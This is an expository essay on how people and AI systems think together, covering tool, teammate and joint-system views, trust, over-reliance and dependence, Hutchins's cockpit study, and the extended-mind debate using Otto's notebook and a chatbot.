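# Models of joint human-AI cognition and the risks of dependence and over-trust

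## The idea of a person and an AI thinking as one system

Joint human-AI cognition is thinking that a person and an AI system do together, as when both contribute to a diagnosis, a legal brief or a computer program. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists study it, but they disagree about whether the object of study is the person, the two partners or the pair as a whole. People who reason with an AI may accept its mistakes, and over months or years they may lose, or never acquire, the ability to do the work without it.

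In a hypothetical case, a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients has a certain disease. An AI system processes the same records and displays its own yes or no, and the doctor then enters the final diagnosis. Working alone, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, so the doctor would make 30 wrong diagnoses and the AI 15. Since there are only two possible answers, whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the doctor has to work out which. When they agree, both may be wrong, and nothing on the screen will indicate the error.

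Now suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time with the AI's advice. Whether that is a good result depends on how we view the pair.

### A tool, a teammate or a single system

When a doctor uses an AI, most people would call the AI a tool, like a stethoscope or a reference book, and credit the doctor with the thinking. On this view, the obvious test is to compare the doctor's results with and without the AI. If the doctor scores 80 with it and 70 without it, they would conclude that the tool works.

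Examiners have long experience of this kind of measurement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews how they have dealt with books, calculators and simulated software in exams. An open-book question has to require something the book does not contain, and the US National Assessment of Educational Progress sorts its mathematics questions by their relation to the calculator. In each case examiners rewrote the questions so that the tool could not do the whole job, but an AI assistant often can do all of it. In the running example, a doctor who forwards the AI's answer without looking at the patient scores 85%, higher than the 80% scored by a doctor who thinks about the advice.

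Peh and colleagues call the success rate of such copying the "AI floor" of a task. Their formula comes from multiple-choice testing, where candidates can guess answers they don't know: P = c + (1 − c)F. F is the chance that the person can do the human part of the task, c is the floor, and P is the overall chance of success. The formula assumes that anyone who cannot do the human part sends on the AI's output. The floor multiplies the information that a result carries about the person by 1 − c/P. With a floor of 85% and a success rate of 90%, a result carries about 6% of the information it would carry without the floor. Such a test would measure the AI much more than the doctor, so Peh and colleagues also measure the person's own understanding with the AI switched off.

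Those who regard the AI as a teammate set a higher standard. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US science academies, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and work towards a common goal. The committee adds that teammates need not be human or humanlike, since people and animals make good teams. It considers a team effective if it performs better than any of its members would alone. The doctor and the AI don't meet that standard if they score 80% together, because one of them scores 85% alone.

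Team researchers also measure whether each member accurately understands what the others know and can do, and whether information reaches the right member at the right time. The committee describes a study of crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft in which one crew member was software. It could exchange messages with the humans in restricted English, but it did not send them the information they needed before they asked for it, which slowed the processing of targets. Over time, the humans also began waiting for requests before sharing information, and coordination broke down across the crew.

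Roles matter too, because some errors do more harm than others. An accuracy figure of 85% doesn't distinguish missed diseases from false alarms. Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning quoted in Bittel's *The Next Generation of AI Won’t Replace Humans* (2026), argues that in cancer screening a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, so the AI's job might be to flag cases the radiologist has overlooked. Bittel cites a 2022 study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms in which pairing a radiologist with an AI raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 2.6 percentage points over the radiologist alone.

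Researchers can also treat the doctor and the AI as a single system with two parts. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people control complex machinery, call such a unit a joint cognitive system. In practice this view overlaps with the team view. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes a human-AI joint cognitive system as two cognitive agents that collaborate. The two views differ mostly in what researchers study. Because a system has to work under real conditions, including bad ones, researchers who take the system view ask how many patients the clinic gets through, what happens when an unusual patient arrives, and how long the doctor needs to take over when the AI fails. The National Academies committee describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The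 reasons only came to light on site, and measuring the accuracy of the AI or the nurses could not have revealed them.

The three views can lead to quite different conclusions about the same data. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on both. The physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources only, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI was therefore useful as a tool, raising scores by seven to ten percentage points, but physician and AI as a team did no better than the AI alone. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%), though its lead over the team was not statistically significant.

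Neither comparison shows how the physician and the AI influenced each other. In a random sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. All three appeared in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the physician went first. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI's output anchored on what the physician had typed. Part of the gap may instead arise because physicians who had already read the AI's list had a reason to add something new. Either way, each partner's contribution depended on the other's and on who went first. This is the best argument for the system view, because it means that accuracy figures collected from the two parts separately, like the 70% and 85% in the running example, may not hold once the parts work together.

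### From symbiosis to agents

These ways of seeing the pair predate today's AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped for a close partnership between people and computers that did not yet exist. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree that cannot reproduce without the wasp that pollinates it, and a wasp that cannot eat without the tree. He distinguished this partnership from the "mechanically extended man", whose machines only extend his arm or eye, and from automated systems in which the remaining operators do whatever the engineers failed to automate. In those systems, he wrote, people are there more to help than to be helped.

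His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of the time he had counted as thinking was spent preparing to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then saw what they showed in a few seconds. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. On this basis he proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things, and that the partnership might last 15 years, or "10 or 500".

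In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He held that people already do this through artifacts, language, methods and training. A computer would be one more artifact, and its arrival would change the other three. He illustrated this with an architect at a screen, working with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect sketches and rearranges a building on a hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart did not claim to raise anyone's native intelligence. He attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained human with language, artifacts and methods. His report is an early and unusually clear statement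 of the system view, whereas Licklider's two dissimilar organisms are an early form of the team view.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. He observed that people give each other goals, whereas a computer needed every step spelled out. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have largely removed that obstacle, because a user can state a goal in ordinary words and refine it in conversation. In November 2026 an OpenAI executive said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026).

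Conversation seems to change what the pair can do. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher on average with an AI than alone. They improved even with a weak model that scored below the typical unaided person, and even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI gave only one-way advice, the pairs gained nothing when the AI was wrong. The doctor in the running example, who sees only a yes or no, is in this less favourable position.

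Models also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, sometimes for hours, with little or no supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, defined as the time a skilled professional needs. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might be quicker. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, which a person often still has to supply. But agents can now also do much of what Licklider reserved for people, such as forming hypotheses. A person who receives the result of several hours of an agent's work is in the doctor's position, but with far more to check than one yes or no.

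### Trust, reliance and dependence

Everyday speech runs several things together under "relying on AI", and the experiments make sense only if one separates them.

Trust is the attitude of expecting an AI to serve one's goal in a situation where it could fail to, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output or handing it a task. A traveller with a nut allergy trusts a translation app if they expect it to translate "no nuts" correctly, and relies on it by showing the waiter the screen and eating what comes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and defines over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating when one should not. It gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six decisions that a language model had made up.

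Cognitive offloading is less worrying. It means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid while continuing to direct and check the work. For example, a shopper might add up the bill on a phone and notice when the total looks too high.

Dependence is a lasting state in which a person without the AI does worse, or gives up sooner, than if they had never used it. For example, someone may well be dependent on a navigation app if they have followed it for years and now get lost in their own town without it, while a neighbour who never used one does not. The comparison must be with never having used the tool, because nearly everyone does worse than usual on the day a useful tool breaks.

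In *Partners in Cognition*, the educational psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) drew a closely related distinction between effects *with* a technology, which appear while person and machine work together, and effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a metronome. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks, and may or may not have a better sense of rhythm afterward. The 80% that the doctor and AI reach together is an effect with the technology. Measuring the AI's effect on the doctor requires testing the doctor again without it.

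In the clinic, trust in an AI and reliance on it can occur separately. A doctor with a full waiting room and four minutes per patient may think poorly of the AI but enter its answer anyway, because there is no time to do anything else. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the wish to save time or reduce workload also drives reliance. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this kind of reliance. Another doctor may think highly of the AI but never use it, because the hospital has not approved it for children.

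A person can also over-rely on an AI while having an accurate opinion of it. A doctor who knows that the AI is right 85% of the time, and follows it every time, will be right more often than by unaided judgement. But the doctor will also accept 15 wrong answers in every 100, and each of these is over-reliance by the definition above.

Dependence can develop while the daily results look excellent. Suppose the doctor catches most of the AI's errors, and the pair does well for two years. Then the system goes down for a week, and the doctor, working alone, is right 62% of the time, while a colleague who began at the same level and never used the AI is still right 70% of the time. A trainee who used the AI from the first day, and who would have reached 70% without it, might also be right 62% of the time. The trainee would be just as dependent as the doctor without having lost any skill.

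## Joint cognitive systems and distributed cognition

If a doctor and an AI perform differently together than they do alone, researchers have to study them together. Researchers in two traditions developed ways to do this decades before language models existed. Cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s, studies how people and machines jointly control a process. Distributed cognition, which grew out of fieldwork on ships and in aircraft, studies how information passes between people, instruments and paper.

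### Keeping a process under control

Cognitive systems engineering came largely out of industrial control rooms. Baxter writes in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that the field's founders were responding to the growing complexity of computerised workplaces, to failures such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and to models of people as fairly simple information processors.

In *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's two books, Bade (2008) quotes their definition of a cognitive system as one that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is a measure of disorder, which tends to increase when things are left alone. For example, an aircraft drifts off course, or a patient's treatment plan goes out of date. An anti-entropic end is to keep something in a state it would not stay in by itself. Baxter says more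 simply that a cognitive system can control what it does. Most living things are cognitive systems, as are organisations and some machines.

An earlier version of the definition, quoted in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, required a cognitive system to manipulate symbols, use knowledge about itself and its surroundings, and be able to view a problem in more than one way. The later version drops these requirements about internal processes, so one can apply it to an AI without settling whether the AI understands anything. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line meets the later definition. The AI in the running example, which displays a yes or no and gets no information about whether it was right, probably doesn't.

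A doctor and the AI she uses for diagnosis form a joint cognitive system. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, explains that such a system needs one cognitive system plus at least one other, or plus an object or rule that it uses in its work. The purpose under study determines where the system ends. The doctor, the AI and the records may be enough if the purpose is to diagnose one patient correctly, but the system also includes the nurses and the booking software if the purpose is to see everyone on the waiting list by Friday.

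Hollnagel and Woods call the relation between the parts of a joint cognitive system "co-agency" rather than interaction. On the interaction view, a person and a machine exchange messages, and a researcher might ask whether a doctor understands the screen. On the co-agency view, they act together on something else, such as an illness or an aircraft's path, and the researcher asks whether they keep it under control. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) describes the parts as physically separate but not functionally separate. A researcher who studied only the interaction would count an AI as a success if the doctor understood every word on the screen and enjoyed using it, even if the patients got worse.

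Control works as a loop. Hollnagel and Lind describe a process whose inputs a decision-maker can change and whose outputs carry information about its state. They define the control problem the same way whether the decision-maker is a person, a computer or both together. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure, measures the pressure a week later and adjusts the dose. This is feedback, a response to what has already happened. Ordering a kidney test in advance, because the drug sometimes harms the kidneys, is feedforward, which means acting on a prediction. Most control needs both, because feedback may come too late and feedforward depends on how good the prediction is. An AI can help with either.

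Time has a strong effect on the loop. Hollnagel and Woods describe four modes of control:

| Mode | Time available | How the system chooses its next action |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Abundant | By predicting the effects of its options, with several goals in view |
| Tactical | Adequate | From plans and past experience |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | From habit or association, with one or two competing goals |
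| Scrambled | Inadequate | More or less at random |

Lindbom and colleagues applied these categories to 22 experienced fire officers, who worked in two groups as command staff in two staged emergencies, a plane crash with 85 passengers and an accident with a truck carrying hazardous goods. Loss of control corresponded to the opportunistic or scrambled mode. This is modest support for the model, because there were only two groups and the description of losing control came from the model itself.

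An AI that saves a doctor time may not move the doctor up the table. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) describes a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to do more work at a faster pace. If the AI saves five minutes per patient, the clinic may book more patients, leaving the doctor no more time than before to check what the AI produces. Woods quotes a review of military equipment which found that devices designed to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks had been used to demand more from their operators. His laws are generalisations from field studies, without effect sizes, so they are more useful for identifying what effects to look for than for predicting how large they will be.

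According to Woods's first law of cooperative systems, which Bade quotes, two parties are not cooperating if either of them does all the work. Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* describes a hypothetical computer consultant that breaks this rule. It asks for data, processes them and displays a solution. The human types in the data and accepts or rejects the solution. Woods argues that the designers have in effect used the human as an interface between the machine and its surroundings. He quotes an account of chip design in which a program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer does not know why the program placed anything where it did, and has to rethink the whole problem to finish the job. A programmer who takes over a half-working change from a coding agent can easily end up in the same position.

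Woods also describes a double bind in which the human is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but may never do so if a mistaken override would do too much harm. Some people instead escape the bind by rejecting everything the machine produces. When a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, by contrast, responsibility and authority generally pass to the specialist together. Woods recommends treating the machine's output as evidence for the person's own decision. The yes or no in the running example is poor evidence because it comes without grounds the doctor could weigh.

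### Amplifiers and interpreters

Hollnagel and Woods also draw on the philosopher Don Ihde to ask how a machine affects its user's contact with the world. In an *embodiment relation*, the machine extends the body and amplifies what the person can do. A doctor using a stethoscope, for example, listens to the heart and hardly notices the instrument. In a *hermeneutic relation*, the machine interprets the world and the person reads the interpretation, as when an operator knows a reactor only through a computer's account of it. In passages that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods warn that the operator's understanding may come to depend on how the screen presents the process, and may be shallow. They thought more sophisticated computers would make this more likely, and they wanted designers to aim for embodiment.

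Reading a chatbot's summary of a document is a clear case of a hermeneutic relation. Suppose a doctor has a 40-page patient file and reads only the half-page summary. If the summary omits an allergy, nothing in it looks wrong, because a summary of a file with no allergy would read the same. The doctor can change the relation by opening the file. Links from each sentence to its source page make this easier, but they help more with false statements than with omissions, since omitted information has no link. A doctor who has already read the file and uses the summary to find things again is much better able to notice both.

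The two relations describe ways of using a machine, so the same code assistant can move from one to the other within an afternoon. When it completes the line a programmer is typing, the programmer is looking at the code itself, and the assistant speeds up the typing. When the programmer asks it to explain an unfamiliar codebase, or receives a thousand changed lines with a note that everything works, the assistant is an interpreter. Even then, the programmer can run the program to see what happens, whereas the reader of a summary can check it only by reading the original.

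Hollnagel and Woods's preference for embodiment can't be followed everywhere, though. Pilots flying in cloud have to read instruments. They land safely because the instruments follow fixed rules that the pilots know, and because other instruments and people can expose a wrong reading. In an airliner's cockpit, much of this checking can happen outside anyone's head.

### What the cockpit remembers

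In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studied an airliner's cockpit as a whole, including its two pilots. He is a cognitive scientist and qualified pilot who had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit. His example is a landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80.

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum safe speed. Below it the aircraft gets too close to a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. Extending the panels too early, while the aircraft is still flying fast, would put too much load on them. The crew therefore has to make each change near the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

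About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet that has a card for about every 2,000 pounds. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40. The pilot props the card up where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.

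Later, as the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first bug. The pilot flying calls for the next setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. Neither has to recall or even read the number 227. On the final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with the card. At 500 feet the pilot who is not flying calls out the height, speed and rate of descent, and after that any deviation of more than five knots from the target speed. A wider orange marker on the dial shows the target. The engineers who drew it did not intend it for measuring, but its base covers about ten knots, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target.

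Hutchins calls this whole process the cockpit's memory, because the crew creates a record, keeps it and later uses it to guide action. The booklet lists the speeds for every weight, so pilots don't need to know them. The bugs mark the speeds for the current landing and stay in place if air traffic control interrupts the crew. Hutchins argues that the bugs give pilots an easier task, seeing whether a needle is near a mark, and leave their memories unchanged. He therefore objects to the usual description of such devices as memory aids.

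The same information is also in several places: on the card, on two dials, in what the pilots say, and probably in their heads. This gives the crew several chances to catch a mistake. If someone picks the wrong card, the weight printed on it will not match the weight on the display a few inches above.

Hutchins's account is a simplified description based on manuals and observation. He did not measure how often crews make or catch errors, and he admits that his account does not show how much the pilots themselves remember. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* agrees that his approach improved on studies of individual pilots, but argues that it still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint cognitive system. His central point holds despite these limits, because it depends only on crews using the speed bugs in this way. Testing the two pilots' memories in a laboratory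 would not show how the cockpit keeps track of its speeds.

A chatbot could also supply the speeds, and more conveniently, but it would be a different kind of memory. The card pairs the same weight with the same speeds on every flight, and the crew cannot change it, whereas a chatbot's answer may vary with the wording of the question and may not show the weight it assumed. Hutchins could also watch most of the cockpit's information move from place to place, but the processing inside a language model is hard to inspect. Researchers can still read the conversation, as Everett and colleagues did when they traced physicians' initial diagnoses into the AI's supposedly independent analysis.

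### Knowing who knows what

Cockpit procedures fix in advance where each piece of information will be, but in most groups people have to work this out for themselves. In the 1980s the American psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term "transactive memory" for a system in which each member of a group knows some things and also knows who knows the rest. One partner in a couple may keep track of birthdays and the other of the tax papers. Each can ask the other for the information they don't keep, and when a letter from the tax office arrives, both know who should deal with it.

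Wegner and two colleagues tested the idea in 1991 with dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the other participants with people they weren't dating. When the pairs had to memorise material without further instructions, the real couples remembered more between them than the new pairs. But the real couples did worse than the new pairs when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember. The imposed division of labour seems to have clashed with the one they already had. An employer who dictates how people and an AI divide tasks might similarly disrupt the way they already work together, though the experiment only involved people.

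A person and a chatbot usually have at most half of such a system. The user can learn what the chatbot is good at, but has to learn it again when a new version comes out. The chatbot has information about what the user knows only if the user has supplied it or a memory feature has stored it. When neither partner in a couple knows where the tax papers are, they usually discover that neither knows by asking each other. A chatbot that lacks the information may still produce a plausible answer, so the user doesn't realize it is missing and has no reason to look elsewhere.

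### Objections to the system view

The definition covers most living things, companies and a person with a hammer, so it may seem too broad to be useful. In practice, according to Baxter, researchers study only joint systems with at least one of three further features: getting a response from the system takes more than a simple action, the machine is partly unpredictable, or events unfold at a pace the user doesn't set. This includes a person using a chatbot, which is partly unpredictable, but excludes a person using a hammer. Two researchers with different purposes can still draw the system's boundaries differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same clinic, so each has to state what the system is for and what it includes.

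Critics can also object that a cockpit has no goals of its own, such as landing. In Bade's account, Hollnagel and Woods answer on pragmatic grounds that it makes sense to describe such systems as having a purpose, which in practice is often just the purpose of the people in them. Neither tradition depends on the stronger claim that an outside object can be part of a person's mind, which philosophers debate as the "extended mind".

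A more serious worry is that talk of systems hides who is responsible. If "the doctor-AI system" misses a cancer, the patient may have nobody to hold to account. Woods anticipates this worry in what he calls laws of responsibility, which state that people create, operate and modify machines for human purposes, however autonomous the machines may be. Studying the system can also reveal responsible people whom an investigator would otherwise overlook. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software unknown to the pilots and their airlines forced the aircraft into a dive. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. An investigator who looked only at the pilots' actions might have blamed pilot error and looked no further. Still, a list of everyone who contributed does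 not settle who should pay or apologise. Hospitals and courts need separate rules for that, and the double bind suggests one such rule, that doctors should not be held responsible for decisions they had no practical power to change.

The most dated premise is Hollnagel and Woods's claim that machines were poor models of their users and would remain so for the foreseeable future. They argued that people adapt well to each other because each person is, in effect, a good model of any other. Interfaces that adapt to the user would therefore fail except in narrow, well-understood settings. Woods drew a related contrast, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, between artificial agents that are "literal minded and disconnected from the world" and people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome.

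Language models, which learn from human writing, are no longer literal-minded in this sense. A user can make a vague, misspelled request and often get what they meant. Hollnagel and Dekker still describe a machine as an automaton with a fixed set of inputs, internal states and outputs, and rules that determine the next state and output. It works only if the user's input belongs to a category it can recognise. This description fits menus and forms well, but a chatbot user does not have to choose from a list. "Disconnected from the world" is also less true of an agent that can run a program and read the result.

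But a good model of people in general isn't a good model of one user. The AI may have no information about whether the doctor is exhausted or which part of its answer the doctor will skip. Adaptation can also do harm. If the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues adapted to the physicians who went first, it lost some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful. The doctor also has a stake in the outcome that the AI lacks, because the doctor faces the patient's family if the diagnosis is wrong.

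### What recent work takes from these traditions

Researchers have begun applying the older theory to current AI. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* builds on a framework presented in 2025 for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, which treats the human and the AI as a joint cognitive system in Hollnagel and Woods's sense. It argues that better AI makes the human's task harder in one respect, because people are badly placed to catch a strong model's subtle fabrications, whereas a weak model's are obvious. It proposes giving people an active part in the work from the start. Designers write out what the human and the AI each do in specific situations, then list the knowledge the human needs for that role, including unwritten knowledge, and how the human will acquire it. This follows Woods's rule closely. The method comes with examples from projects,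 but these do not establish that people who work this way catch more errors.

Hollnagel and Dekker, extending a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about automation, stress how much people do to make technology work. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new monitors were unsuitable for following rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians had to label the channels, reset the sensors and call up a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A list of the monitor's features would have left out this work, and the monitor would have been less useful if the staff had not been free to improvise.

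The 2025 description of a joint cognitive system as two collaborating cognitive agents narrows the theory by leaving out the objects and rules that Hollnagel and Woods included. Hutchins's cockpit has two pilots, two dials, a booklet and a checklist, which together catch errors that one pilot with one instrument might miss. Hospitals have similar checks, such as a second reader for scans or a pharmacist who queries an odd dose. An experiment with one physician, one AI and a set of written cases has none of these checks, so its error rate may be higher than that of a working clinic, or lower if the clinic adds interruptions and time pressure.

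## Whether an AI can be part of a person's mind

Hutchins could describe a cockpit's memory without deciding whether the speed bugs were part of any pilot's mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) made the bolder claim that a notebook can contain some of a person's beliefs in the same sense as a brain does. Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

If this argument is right and also applies to chatbots, someone who loses access to a chatbot may lose part of their mind, and a test of their unaided performance measures only the rest of it.

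### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with thinking as an activity, using the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so anyone who excludes it must be relying on its location outside the skull, and whether that location matters is the point in dispute.

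Philosophers call the general rule behind this example the parity principle. Under this principle, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the head. They describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because people keep their beliefs while their minds are on other things. According to Clark and Chalmers, stored information counts as a belief because of its role in what someone does. Inga's memory of the address, together with her wish to see the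 exhibition, explains where she walks. Otto's notebook entry explains his walk in the same way, so they conclude that he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address itself when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. The extra step is sometimes needed, because if Otto leaves the notebook on a bus, only a belief about the notebook explains why he goes looking for it. But he can have that belief as well as one about the address, so the example doesn't refute their argument.

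Clark and Chalmers don't think that every written address is a belief of whoever might read it. They list four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

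Clark and Chalmers consider the first three criteria crucial. They consider the fourth, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, arguable, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the criteria for most users.

Another objection is that a person's real mind is whatever they can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers agree that the brain's portable abilities are interesting in their own right. But they argue that a notebook that is nearly always there when Otto needs it is portable enough, and that brains also fail at times, as when people are asleep or drunk.

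### Coupled to a mind or part of one

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. A pianist's fingers and the piano's keys affect each other continuously during a performance, but nobody thinks the keys are part of the hand. Similarly, Otto may be unable to manage without the notebook even though none of his thinking happens in it. As a criterion for what counts as thinking, Adams and Aizawa propose that it must involve states with a meaning of their own, which would exclude ink on paper because its meaning depends on people agreeing how to read it.

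Clark answers that nobody claims the notebook thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it belongs to a mind because of what it contributes to the whole. On meaning, he argues that someone who solves a problem by picturing a Venn diagram is surely thinking, although overlapping circles mean what they do only by convention. The point about neurons is fair, but it doesn't explain how to tell a contribution to someone's thinking from a mere influence on it. The parity principle was supposed to settle this, but it can do so only where people already agree about which processes in the head count as thinking.

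Philosophers dispute whether a language model's internal states have a meaning of their own. If they do, the model meets Adams and Aizawa's criterion for thinking, but the thinking might be the model's and not the user's. Clark and Chalmers would not see this as a barrier to the model being part of the user's mind, because they allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's mind may contain some of the other's beliefs.

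Later defenders of the extended mind rely less on resemblance to the brain. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives their example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who had to keep a great many parts ready and used props, plot diagrams and their positions on the stage to remember them. These aids are useful because they work differently from memory in the brain. An AI that compares a patient's record with thousands of others also does something no doctor's brain could do, so the parity principle can't be applied to it directly. The later view can include such an AI, but it mainly explains why an aid is valuable, and a valuable aid may still not be part of a person's mind. Whether it is has to depend on how the person uses it.

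### Otto with a chatbot

Suppose Otto replaces the notebook with a chatbot on his phone. The chatbot's memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations and adds some of them to the text the language model receives. On Monday he tells the chatbot that the museum is on 53rd Street, and on Friday he asks where the museum is.

Whether a chatbot meets the condition of constant use for being part of a person's mind depends on how often that person uses it. It meets the condition for someone who asks it before most decisions, but not for someone who opens it twice a week.

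Access is easy with a charged phone and a connection, but a search can miss a stored fact. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, gave a language model access to 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When a user asked a question, an app searched for the passages closest to it in meaning and passed them to the model. The system could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the texts were divided into 7,931 paragraphs. When they were divided into 1,086 longer sections instead, the search missed every mention of Lolo, and the model's response gave no indication that Clark had a cat. If Otto can't find something in a notebook, he can still look through it page by page.

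Otto may well accept the chatbot's answers automatically, but he has accepted only some of what it tells him in the past. He supplied the address himself on Monday. If the chatbot adds that the museum closes at half past five, the closing time may come from its training or a web page, and Otto has never considered it before. It seems more sensible to keep the condition of past acceptance, though Clark and Chalmers half suggest dropping it. Without that condition, Otto, if he trusts the chatbot enough, already believes whatever it would tell him about Portuguese tax law or the moons of Saturn, without ever having thought about either. With it, the chatbot's memory of what Otto has told it might hold some of his beliefs, while its new answers are information he has yet to consider.

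### The trouble with automatic acceptance

Otto has good reason to accept what is in his notebook without checking, because he wrote it, but a chatbot's user usually has less reason to accept what it produces. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that automatic acceptance is one of the classic conditions for being part of a mind, and that it is also, in their reading of the experiments, the main failure of people working with AI. Someone who uses a language model well will check its output, so the condition isn't met and the model is, in their words, "consulted, not extended".

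Oddly, this implies that a doctor who enters an AI's every answer unread has a better claim to have extended her mind than a doctor who catches the same AI's errors, and who therefore counts as merely using a tool.

People automatically accept their own memories, even though some are false. An AI could likewise be part of a person's mind and still be wrong, so whether it is part of their mind is a separate question from whether they are wise to trust it. It would be a mistake to recommend an AI because it has become part of its users' minds.

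One could also understand acceptance as a default that holds until something seems wrong. Inga trusts her memory until she feels a doubt or sees a street sign that doesn't match, and then she checks. A person could treat an AI the same way, but this works only if there are signs of trouble to notice. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' stated confidence was mostly 80 to 100%, whether or not their answers were right. A user of such a model would see little to make them doubt a wrong answer.

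### Extension without automatic acceptance

*Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. On this view, a mind that includes outside resources is nothing new, and the interesting differences are between good and bad hybrids. This emphasis is probably right, but it leaves open whether a particular chatbot is part of a person's mind or just something the person consults.

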